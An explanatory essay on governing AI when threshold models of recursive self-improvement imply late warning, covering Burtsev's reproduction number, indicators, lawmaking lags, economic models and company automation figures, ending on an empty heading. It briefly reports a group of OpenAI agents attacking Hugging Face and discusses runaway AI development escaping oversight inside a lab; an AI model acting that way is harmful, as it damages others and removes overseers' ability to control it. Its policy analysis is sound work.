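# Governing AI when threshold models predict late warning of an intelligence explosion

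## What do threshold models say, and why would warning come late?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress in which AI doing AI research compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually dated to 1965), which describes a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

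Under wait-and-see governance, officials hold back costly measures until they observe harm or an acceleration in AI progress. This works only if the acceleration becomes visible while there is still time to respond, and some recent mathematical models of AI research suggest that it might not.

Good's argument rests on a feedback loop. People use AI to help build the next AI system, and if the new system is better at research, it contributes more to building its own successor. The loop already operates in a modest form. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists cases in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code of new AI systems. Greater AI research automation, meaning the share of AI development work that AI systems do and how independently they do it, would change the scale.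 Only some thousands of people work on the most advanced systems today. Companies can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side, so automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 summary from GovAI, which researches AI governance.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a machine that can do AI research might not set off an explosion. Ideas may become harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Or progress may be limited by some input that AI cannot supply, such as computing power for experiments or a researcher's sense of what is worth trying. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a one percent rise in the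 stock of knowledge has raised the pace of discovery by well under one percent, so steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

In a threshold model, feedback from AI to AI research dies out below a critical value and compounds above it. Similarly, a disease outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average and fades if each infects fewer than one. For AI, the corresponding measure is the recursive reproduction number, R, which is the ratio of feedback gain to the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is below one, the system is subcritical, and the effect of any single improvement fades over later development cycles. When R is above one, the system is supercritical, and gains compound.

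### Burtsev's model

The late-warning argument follows most directly from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper from September 2026. Burtsev measures capability by cost. He takes a fixed set of tasks and a fixed standard of quality, works out the cheapest way to complete each task, and averages the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. Constant speed on this scale means that costs fall by the same percentage every year. Four quantities then describe the loop:

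- The recursive gain, *a*, is how strongly a small rise in AI research capability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain, between zero and one, that survives the development pipeline of testing, integration, training and deployment.
- Frontier hardening, σ, is the rate at which direct research gets less productive as capability advances.
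- The delay, τ, is the time between an improvement and its return as greater research productivity in a successor system.

The reproduction number combines three of them:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

With *a* = 3 and σ = 2, R is 0.75 if half of each gain survives the pipeline, and improvements fade. If a company then streamlines its testing and integration so that four fifths survive, R rises to 1.2 and improvements compound, although the models are no more capable. Closure also differs from autonomy. It can be high in a laboratory full of human reviewers if they check and adopt AI-written work quickly, and low in a fully autonomous system if most of its output fails the tests.

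Money, staff and computing power do not appear in the formula. In Burtsev's basic model they raise the speed of research, but higher speed exhausts the easy ideas faster in the same proportion as it strengthens the feedback, so the two effects cancel. Rapid progress can therefore be entirely subcritical, and slow progress can be supercritical. (More computing power can still raise R indirectly, for instance if it lets a company test and adopt AI-written improvements that it would otherwise have dropped.)

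Cunningham and colleagues independently derive a closely related threshold from economic elasticities. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. For the argument about warning, it is enough that years of progress are compressed into months.

### How slowly a gain grows near the threshold

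Suppose a laboratory makes a small extra improvement. Burtsev's equations give the rate, λ, at which its effect eventually grows or shrinks. Near the threshold,

$$\lambda \approx \frac{v\sigma(R-1)}{1+v\sigma R\tau}$$

where *v* is the current speed of progress. The product *v*σ is the rate at which a small lead would erode if there were no feedback at all. To put numbers in, let *v*σ be 2 per year, so that a lead without feedback loses about 86 percent of its value in a year, and let the delay be half a year.

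At R = 1.1, λ is a little under 0.1 per year, and a gain takes about 7 years to double. At R = 0.9, a gain takes a little under 7 years to halve. After one year, the only difference between the two cases is that a small gain has grown by a tenth in the first and shrunk by a tenth in the second, on top of whatever progress was happening anyway. Because λ passes smoothly through zero as R passes one, crossing the threshold changes little that anyone could see at the time.

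Growth is faster further above the threshold. At R = 2 the approximation is no longer accurate, but the exact equation, λ + *v*σ = *v*σR·e^(−λτ), gives a doubling time of about 11 months.

These times depend heavily on the choice of *v*σ. Burtsev's reference trajectory starts at about 0.08 per year without feedback, and at that value a ratio of 1.1 would mean a doubling time of more than eighty years. The delay also limits λ, which cannot exceed (ln R)/τ however much a company spends. With a half-year cycle, a gain at R = 2 doubles at most once every six months, and a gain at R = 1.1 at most once every 3.6 years. Ord finds a similar role for what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If that time stays above some minimum, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large each step becomes.

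Slow compounding just above the threshold is not dangerous in itself, because if R settled at 1.1 there would be years in which to notice. The worry is that R keeps climbing after it passes one, so that the system is already far above the threshold by the time the compounding is plain in the data. Burtsev's scenarios include such a climb because he assumes that χ rises as AI gets more capable. This is a reasonable guess, since better systems presumably produce work that passes more tests, but the case for alarm depends on it.

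### The scenarios

Burtsev runs the model forward with different values of *a* and everything else fixed. On his scale, today's capability is 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm is 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a specified set of economically or scientifically important tasks, at 0.5. He places superintelligence, meaning substantially greater performance under the same tests, at 0.8. The starting values of R below follow from his formula, with initial values χ = 0.5 and σ = 2.

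| Scenario | *a* | R at the start | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.75 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

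The interval from AGI to superintelligence ranges from 72 years to less than six months, but neither figure is a forecast. Burtsev chose the baseline speed so that AGI without feedback arrives in 2050, in line with surveys of experts, and he picked a half-year delay as plausible. He says that direct evidence does not constrain the recursive gain, the shape of the hardening or how steeply closure rises. The 72 years, for example, comes from assuming that research productivity falls with the square of the remaining distance to the limit. The table does show that, in one simple model, the transition can take a human lifetime or a few months depending on the strength of a feedback nobody has measured.

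The weak scenario best shows why warning could come late. Solving Burtsev's equation for it gives an R above one from a little before year three until about year seven and a half, with a peak near 1.06. Throughout that period, the speed of progress stays at 93 or 94 percent of its starting value, whereas without feedback it would have fallen to about 58 percent by the end. The compounding therefore offsets a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. Someone plotting capability against time would see a nearly straight line, and would need a good independent estimate of how much harder research was getting to realise that anything unusual was happening. AGI still arrives 11 years earlier than in the baseline.

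In the rapid scenario, R is 3.75 from the first day. The acceleration multiplier is the current speed of AI progress divided by its speed in an earlier period, here the start of the run. Solving the equation again gives a multiplier of only 1.08 after one year and about 1.45 after two. It reaches 2x after roughly 2.7 years and nearly 6x after four, and AGI follows six months after that. Cunningham and colleagues call measuring AI capabilities "notoriously difficult", and the first year's 8 percent increase in speed would be hard to tell from noise. Even in this scenario, the most explosive Burtsev considers, officials who waited for progress to double its speed would have some warning, though late, with less than two years left before AGI and a little over two before superintelligence.

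Feedback can also speed up progress a good deal without R ever reaching the threshold. In smooth scaling, R stays below one, yet AGI comes about 2.7 years sooner than without feedback and superintelligence about 22 years sooner. An observer who saw progress speed up would still have to work out the AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the speed-up caused by using AI in research rather than by more computing power, money or staff. Even that part could come from a subcritical loop, in which R is below one.

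Supercritical periods need not last, either. As capability nears the limit of a research paradigm, σ grows without bound and R falls back towards zero. In Burtsev's model this ends every episode of compounding, although a scientific breakthrough can raise the limit and start another. Shortages of chips or electricity can also restrict what companies deploy. These constraints affect how far an explosion goes, but they may take effect only after capability has passed the levels that worry people. In the rapid scenario, for example, both AGI and superintelligence arrive within a single supercritical episode.

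A regulator who assessed companies one at a time could also miss the threshold, because an industry can cross it while every company in it remains below. Burtsev extends the model to several laboratories that learn from each other through shared software, publications and staff who change jobs. If two identical laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances, each is subcritical alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In one of his illustrative scenarios, an open ecosystem of three individually subcritical actors goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, faster than a set of closed laboratories whose leader starts right at the threshold.

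### Three kinds of warning

"Warning" can mean several things here, and the models make a case for lateness in only one of them.

A bend in the capability trend is a lagging indicator, meaning it appears only after progress has sped up. In the weak and rapid scenarios, the bend can be small even in years when R is already above one.

Changes in the loop's own parameters, by contrast, come before the acceleration they cause, so measurements of them are leading indicators. Such changes include more AI-generated work surviving the pipeline, shorter development cycles, and each improvement in AI research ability doing more for the next one. Burtsev concludes that these changes "may become detectable before the most visible phase of acceleration", so a late bend in the trend does not imply that all warning is late. They are hard to measure in practice because, according to a January 2026 report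 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence about AI research automation comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

The third kind is a visible accident, and its timing has no fixed relation to R. An AI system can do serious damage while the loop is far below the threshold if its operators contain it badly, and the loop can pass well above the threshold without any accident that the public hears about. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cunningham and colleagues still put the loop below its threshold that year, though strengthening. Officials can learn about containment and oversight from an attack like this, but very little about whether gains in research ability have begun to compound. In the account of the paper behind GovAI's summary in Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar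 incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), people would have less time and less knowledge to notice and correct such failures once AI was accelerating its own development.

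## When does waiting for clear evidence leave too little time?

Waiting for clear evidence leaves too little time when the response lag is longer than the lead time. The response lag is the time from a warning to a measure that is in force and works. The lead time is the time from a signal that convinces officials to the point after which the measure no longer helps. When the response lag is shorter than the lead time, waiting does little harm and avoids imposing measures that turn out to be unnecessary.

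The deadline for effective action depends on the measure. For instance, a duty to test AI systems before they work on AI research achieves little once those systems have designed their successors.

### An illustration

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the acceleration multiplier minus one (the extra speed over the earlier period) doubles every 5 months, and the response lag is 24 months. If a response begins when the multiplier is $m_0$, it takes effect when the multiplier is

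$$m = 1 + (m_0 - 1)\cdot 2^{24/5}$$

During the two-year lag, the excess over the old speed of progress grows by a factor of about 28. A response begun at 2x therefore takes effect at about 29x, and one begun at 1.1x takes effect at about 3.8x. The lag contains about 18 years of progress at the old speed if it starts at 2x, and about 3.6 years if it starts at 1.1x.

The result is very sensitive to both assumptions:

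| Response begins at | 24-month lag, doubling every 5 months | 24-month lag, doubling every 12 months | 6-month lag, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 3.8x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 1.3x | 9.4x | 2.2x | 1.7x |
| 2x | 29x | 5x | 3.3x |

Nobody has measured the doubling time. In Burtsev's rapid scenario the extra speed doubles roughly every five to seven months, so the example is close to the fast end of what he considers. In that scenario, a response begun at 2x with the same 24-month lag would take effect about two months after AGI and three months before superintelligence.

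Starting the response at 1.1x would leave more time, but a 10 percent rise in speed is very hard to tell from noise. Suppose analysts can measure a year's progress with a standard error of 15 percent, which may be optimistic. Even with no acceleration, they would get a reading of 1.1x or higher about one year in four. If they waited for 1.3x, false alarms would fall to about one year in forty, but the response would take effect at about 9x. Averaging over longer periods reduces the noise but adds delay. On the 5-month path, the average speed over the past year reaches 2x only when the current speed is already about 3x.

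Waiting can also turn out to be the better choice. Suppose growth follows the same path up to 2x and then stops at a bottleneck, such as computing power for experiments. Officials who waited until 2x would have lost nothing, while those who imposed burdensome measures at 1.1x would have done so to prevent an explosion that was never coming. The two paths are identical until the multiplier reaches 2x, so officials could not tell them apart by measuring speed alone. They would need evidence about the causes, such as whether research was already short of computing power.

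### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. That figure overstates the lag for advanced AI, because the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The lag was about 44 months if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is arguably when the signal came.

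New York was faster. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, in March 2025 and passed it that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after it was introduced. So 24 months is a reasonable figure for a fairly quick law. But both periods end when the rules take effect, and it takes longer to find out whether they work.

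These lags also come from legislatures that were creating new powers from scratch and were not facing an emergency. Regulators who already have a power can move much faster. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, less than two weeks after a data leak at ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users almost immediately. The authority was enforcing a privacy law that had applied since 2018. So if legislatures write the law in advance, most of the response lag can come before the warning.

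During an intelligence explosion, though, officials would face many problems at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes a series of "grand challenges" that would arrive far faster than human institutions are designed to handle. A government that could handle any one of them in two years might take much longer to handle ten.

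### Would anyone recognise the signal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt the assumption made so far, that officials will eventually see a signal that convinces them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they answer no, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. They think there is a decent chance that AI development gets out of control once AI can automate all of AI research, and that this could in theory happen quietly inside a laboratory. They compare this to primate evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have no extra component for being very smart, so someone who looked only at the brains could not have said which species would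 reach the moon.

The timing argument is that the lead time may be zero. If so, any response that waits for the signal will come too late, and only earlier action can work. But not knowing where a threshold lies is not evidence that it is near. The same reasoning would have supported a halt ten years ago, when there turned out to be years to spare. The word "quietly" also describes what outsiders would notice. The company's own staff could in principle see the leading indicators, such as how much AI-written work passes the company's tests. If outsiders don't notice the crossing, that will be partly because nobody required the company to report those indicators.

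Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 percent of the time, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted. Yudkowsky attributes this to everyone looking calm while they check whether the others are worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He argues that there will be many signs that AGI is coming but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people can always explain away any one advance. When a computer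 beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, many observers concluded that chess was easier than they had thought.

He adds that experts often fail to foresee a development even when they are about to achieve it themselves. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted the essay's warning that those who wait will not act "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

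The examples show that confident experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose famous surprises and did not count the times experts correctly predicted that a technology was far off. His social argument seems stronger to me than his historical one, but it is also dated.

 

People who worry about an intelligence explosion no longer risk looking foolish in the way Yudkowsky described, and the economists and governance researchers cited above discuss one openly. But they still don't agree on which observation should trigger action. A commenter on his essay pointed out that people leave a building when an alarm sounds partly because schools drill them to. Officials could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone in advance and rehearse the response to it. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule this out, because a fire alarm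 is also a convention that somebody had to set up.

Some people expect an accident to serve as the warning. In *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons to doubt this. First, an AI disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a system well short of superintelligence, so people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI for defence. Second, people may fail to act even when the lesson is clear. Biosecurity experts had warned about lax laboratories before COVID, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted around the world after the pandemic, whether or not a laboratory caused it.

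Their other examples suggest that shocks lead to action when people are already prepared to act. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes and flew to the moon two years later, because its engineers already understood the spacecraft. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. So an accident can shorten the response lag a great deal, but mostly for measures that somebody has already worked out.

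*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known case for expecting good warning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reasons that a somewhat worse version of any technology is easier to build than the full one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the strongest ones exist. His testable prediction is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent recently, so people would notice it.

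In response to the comparison with primates, Christiano also argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so it is unsurprising that the ability appeared suddenly once brains grew. AI companies try to make every version of their systems as useful as they can, which should produce smoother progress. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a large exception to the historical pattern. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his later debate with Yudkowsky.

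But gradual change can still be fast. The illustration above has no jumps, yet it goes from 2x to 29x in two years. Christiano expected the process to take only a few years and thought people could easily mishandle it if they didn't prepare in advance. His test also concerns the economy, whereas the feedback loop runs through AI research. Companies could speed up their own research well before hospitals, factories and government offices had reorganised around the results, and growth figures would then be a late signal. If Christiano is right that weaker systems will be useful everywhere, this gap is small and officials get several years of obvious warning, which is enough for a law on New York's timetable but probably not for one on the EU's.

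### What early action costs

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, since some will be wrong.

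Economists use "option value" to mean the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If an intelligence explosion could do irreversible harm, option value is a reason to restrain AI development, because restraint keeps open the choice of stopping. But it is also a reason to wait before adopting a rule that would be costly and hard to repeal.

Making a rule easy to repeal can greatly lower the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit a year for ten years and fully prevents a loss of 200 units that would otherwise occur if the runaway case is real. Suppose also that a year is long enough to learn which case is real. If nobody can repeal the rule, it is worth adopting when the probability of the runaway case is above 5 percent. If officials can drop it after the first year, that threshold falls to about 0.5 percent. The real probability and costs are unknown, so these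 figures are only an illustration. Easy repeal also has a drawback, since a government under pressure can drop a good rule as easily as a bad one.

Economists have also built fuller models of how to regulate a technology whose harms are unknown, and their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster will happen, and each year without one makes it seem less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability is 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about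 8 percent. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later, with full adoption taking about 40 years. If the technology grows faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities.

The result depends on adoption being hard to reverse and on damage large enough to outweigh the benefits. It also depends on people learning as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they make this last assumption mostly for simplicity. They are a little more cautious in the abstract of the version published in 2024, where they describe the adoption path as "typically" convex and limit the finding about faster growth to cases where the damage is large.

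Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, harm shows up only through use, and the more people use AI the likelier they are to discover it. Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in one period, *d* the damage if AI is harmful (with *d* greater than *b*), μ the probability that it is harmful, and δ the weight given to the second of two periods. If people can reverse adoption, full adoption at once is worth more than none when

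$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b > 0$$

The first two terms are the expected gain now, and the third is the gain from continuing later if no harm appears. With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, full adoption is best whenever the probability of harm is below about 39 percent. Without the value of learning, the limit would be 25 percent. If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is best only below about 15 percent, and adopting halfway is best when the probability of harm is 25 percent.

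Gans considers harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which people can notice while they are still small and then act on. For such harms, his model supports waiting for evidence, and even speeding up AI use. It fits an intelligence explosion less well, because using AI in AI research would reveal the danger but also drives the feedback loop. The reassurance in Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not easily apply here either. They assume that a year without visible harm is a sign of safety, but in a threshold model the years just before and just after the threshold is crossed look much the same.

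Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either cares less about the harms than society does or gains more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed outcome of any policy, whatever the company knows or wants. The regulator caps how far the technology can scale in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The company can go slower, and society benefits if it does so because it has learned something worrying. Among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later (the proof of this part covers a finite number of technology levels).

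They also point out that going slowly allows time for safety research and for legal rules, which take a while to put in place. However, the regulator in their model can act without delay. In every period, it can observe how far the company has scaled and change the cap, and the penalty is so severe that no company would exceed it. A government that already had this power in law could respond to a reading of 1.3x by lowering the cap. Otherwise it would first have to pass the law, and in the illustration above the multiplier would be past 9x before the cap applied.

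## Which measurements could show a threshold approaching?

Officials who could track the leading indicators would not have to wait for the acceleration. Burtsev names the quantities that researchers would have to estimate. A handful of AI companies hold most of the data.

| Quantity | What someone could measure | Who holds the data | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive gain, *a* | How much faster the same research tasks go with each new AI system than with the last one | AI companies; outside testers who pay participants | Leads |
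| Operational closure, χ | The fraction of AI-written code and experiments that passes review and reaches the next system | AI companies | Leads |
| Delay, τ | The time from a model's first internal use to the first successor built with its help | AI companies; outsiders see release dates | Leads |
| Frontier hardening, σ | The extra computing power and staff time that each further gain takes, with AI help held fixed | AI companies; outsiders can make rough estimates | Leads, but needs several model generations to estimate |
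| Transfer between companies | How soon one company's method or tool raises research output at another | No single organisation | Leads |
| Speed of progress | Scores on public tests over time | Anyone | Lags |

A quantity that leads changes early, but slow reporting can cancel this advantage. If the extra speed doubles every five months, as in the earlier illustration, it will have more than doubled by the time anyone reads a six-month-old figure.

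Frontier hardening is probably the hardest quantity to measure, because hardly anyone in these companies still works without AI. Burtsev's equations suggest an indirect test that avoids this problem by tracking research productivity, the progress a company makes with a fixed amount of computing power and staff. Hardening lowers productivity with each advance, and feedback from AI raises it. Ignoring the delay, R is above one if productivity rises from one generation to the next and below one if it falls.

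Suppose a company's speed of progress goes up by 40 percent in a year. If its extra chips and staff would have raised the speed by 50 percent on their own, productivity fell by about 7 percent and the loop is subcritical. If they would have raised it by only 30 percent, productivity rose by about 8 percent and the loop is supercritical. Telling these cases apart requires estimating the effect of the extra resources to within about ten percentage points either way, which is difficult. A scientific breakthrough made without AI would also raise productivity for a while, so one year of rising productivity is weak evidence that the loop is supercritical.

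### Anthropic's automation index

The companies mostly publish something else, namely how much of the research work AI does. The scale behind the best-known figure comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its entries for computer researchers are too broad to be useful here. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Within them it lists more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and it rates each task from 0 to 5:

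- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for instance for looking something up.
- **2 (assists):** AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- **3 (collaborates):** AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
- **4 (leads):** AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
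- **5 (autonomous):** AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. It also warns that AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss that progress.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied this scale to its own work in September 2026. Its prototype R&D Automation Index uses Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), and Anthropic's own models rated the work. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives 1 percent for March, so nearly all of the rise came between March and August. By August, more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and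 none was at level 5.

The rise looks abrupt partly because the headline figure counts only work that has reached level 4. Suppose automation levels were continuous and spread across the work in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 levels. The share at level 4 or above would be 1 percent when the average was 3.07 and 26 percent when it was 3.74. An average gain of two thirds of a level in half a year would then explain the whole jump. If the average kept climbing at the same pace, the share would be about 85 percent by February 2027. The curve is invented, but it shows that steady improvement could produce a steep rise in the index.

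The choice of rater matters too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI judge AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. A rater that was equally generous in both months would overstate the level but get the trend roughly right. The trend would be suspect if staff had simply begun to describe Claude's part in their work more fully. Outsiders could catch many of these errors by rating a random sample of the same records. The series is also still short, starting in August 2025 according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

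### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's figures, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort the tasks that researchers gave its agents by how long a person would need, then measured how often the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition of an "intern", which allows for human direction, so the word is fair. The figure leaves out failed tasks, and the analysis covers only tasks with a clear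 outcome, so it provides little evidence about how agents do on vaguer work.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every working day of human labour, and that the median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on AI at public prices. Both figures measure input, so an agent that runs all night on a bad idea raises them. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

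Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. These small changes may be better evidence about the feedback loop than the totals are. If agents are fixing faults that used to delay experiments, development cycles may be getting shorter, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not published the length of its cycles.

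### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 50 to write and debug code, 30 for experiments to run on the company's chips, and 20 for people to decide what to try and to judge the results. An AI system then takes over all the coding and does it ten times as fast. The project now takes 55 days, so research is about 1.8 times as fast, with AI doing what used to be half of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would make research only twice as fast. If people also need 10 extra days to check the AI's code, the project takes 65 days and research is about 1.5 times as fast.

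The next model matters even more for a threshold. If it makes coding ten times faster again, and we ignore the extra checking, the project shrinks from 55 days to 50.5. Research gets only 9 percent faster, although the model improved by as much as its predecessor did. In Burtsev's terms, the recursive gain has collapsed, because almost all the remaining time goes to chips and human decisions, which AI isn't speeding up. A large one-off speed-up can therefore leave the loop subcritical.

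This can also go the other way. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and everything else takes as long as before. Research is then twice as fast when AI does half of the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. The move from 90 to 99 percent would look minor on an automation index, yet it would bring far more acceleration than everything before it. (Chips would probably limit the speed long before 100x.)

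But there is no reason to expect safety until the last few percentage points of automation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research (METR 2026). In the simple calculation above, research is already five times as fast when AI does 80 percent of the work.

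An automation index would be more informative if it also described the work that is not yet automated. If that is mainly waiting for chips, further automation will add little speed until the company buys more chips or learns to need fewer. If it is mostly judgement about which experiments to run, a model with good judgement could suddenly speed up research a lot. Epoch AI's task list could distinguish these cases, but Anthropic's single figure does not.

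### Code share, task length and public indices

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to collect. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, and Google had reported 50 percent for its new code. The two companies may count differently, and the measure gives an unneeded line of code the same weight as one that fixed a training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also reports that the company's engineers were each producing about eight times as much code as in an earlier period.

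Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain in research from that eightfold rise in code output. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, faster coding could at most double code output. Since output rose eightfold, engineers must be writing a lot of code with less thought or checking, or code they would once have judged not worth writing, such as quick trials of more ideas. The average line is presumably worth less than before. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

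The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Burtsev's model can represent this because it lets operational closure depend on the scale of the work as well as the ability of the models. When AI writes code faster than people can review it, a smaller fraction of the potential gain gets through, so the share of code written by AI can rise while R falls. The share of AI-written changes that reach the next model and still work there would be a better number to ask for.

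METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. Outsiders can measure it, but METR's tasks are mostly well specified. Epoch AI contrasts training a small model with running five projects at once in a million-line codebase with no clear criterion for success. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what it can measure without new tasks. Tests with such a limit are least useful when progress is fastest, because models reach the limit sooner. On CORE-Bench, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly reached the maximum score.

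Capability indices combine many tests (37 in the Epoch Capabilities Index), so no single test matters as much. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that an upward bend in benchmark results would be the clearest signal of an acceleration, but he warns that one strong result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that companies can't sustain. The Epoch index would rise in the same way whether AI had sped up research or companies had spent more. It's also a lagging indicator, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it.

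### Can researchers judge their own speed?

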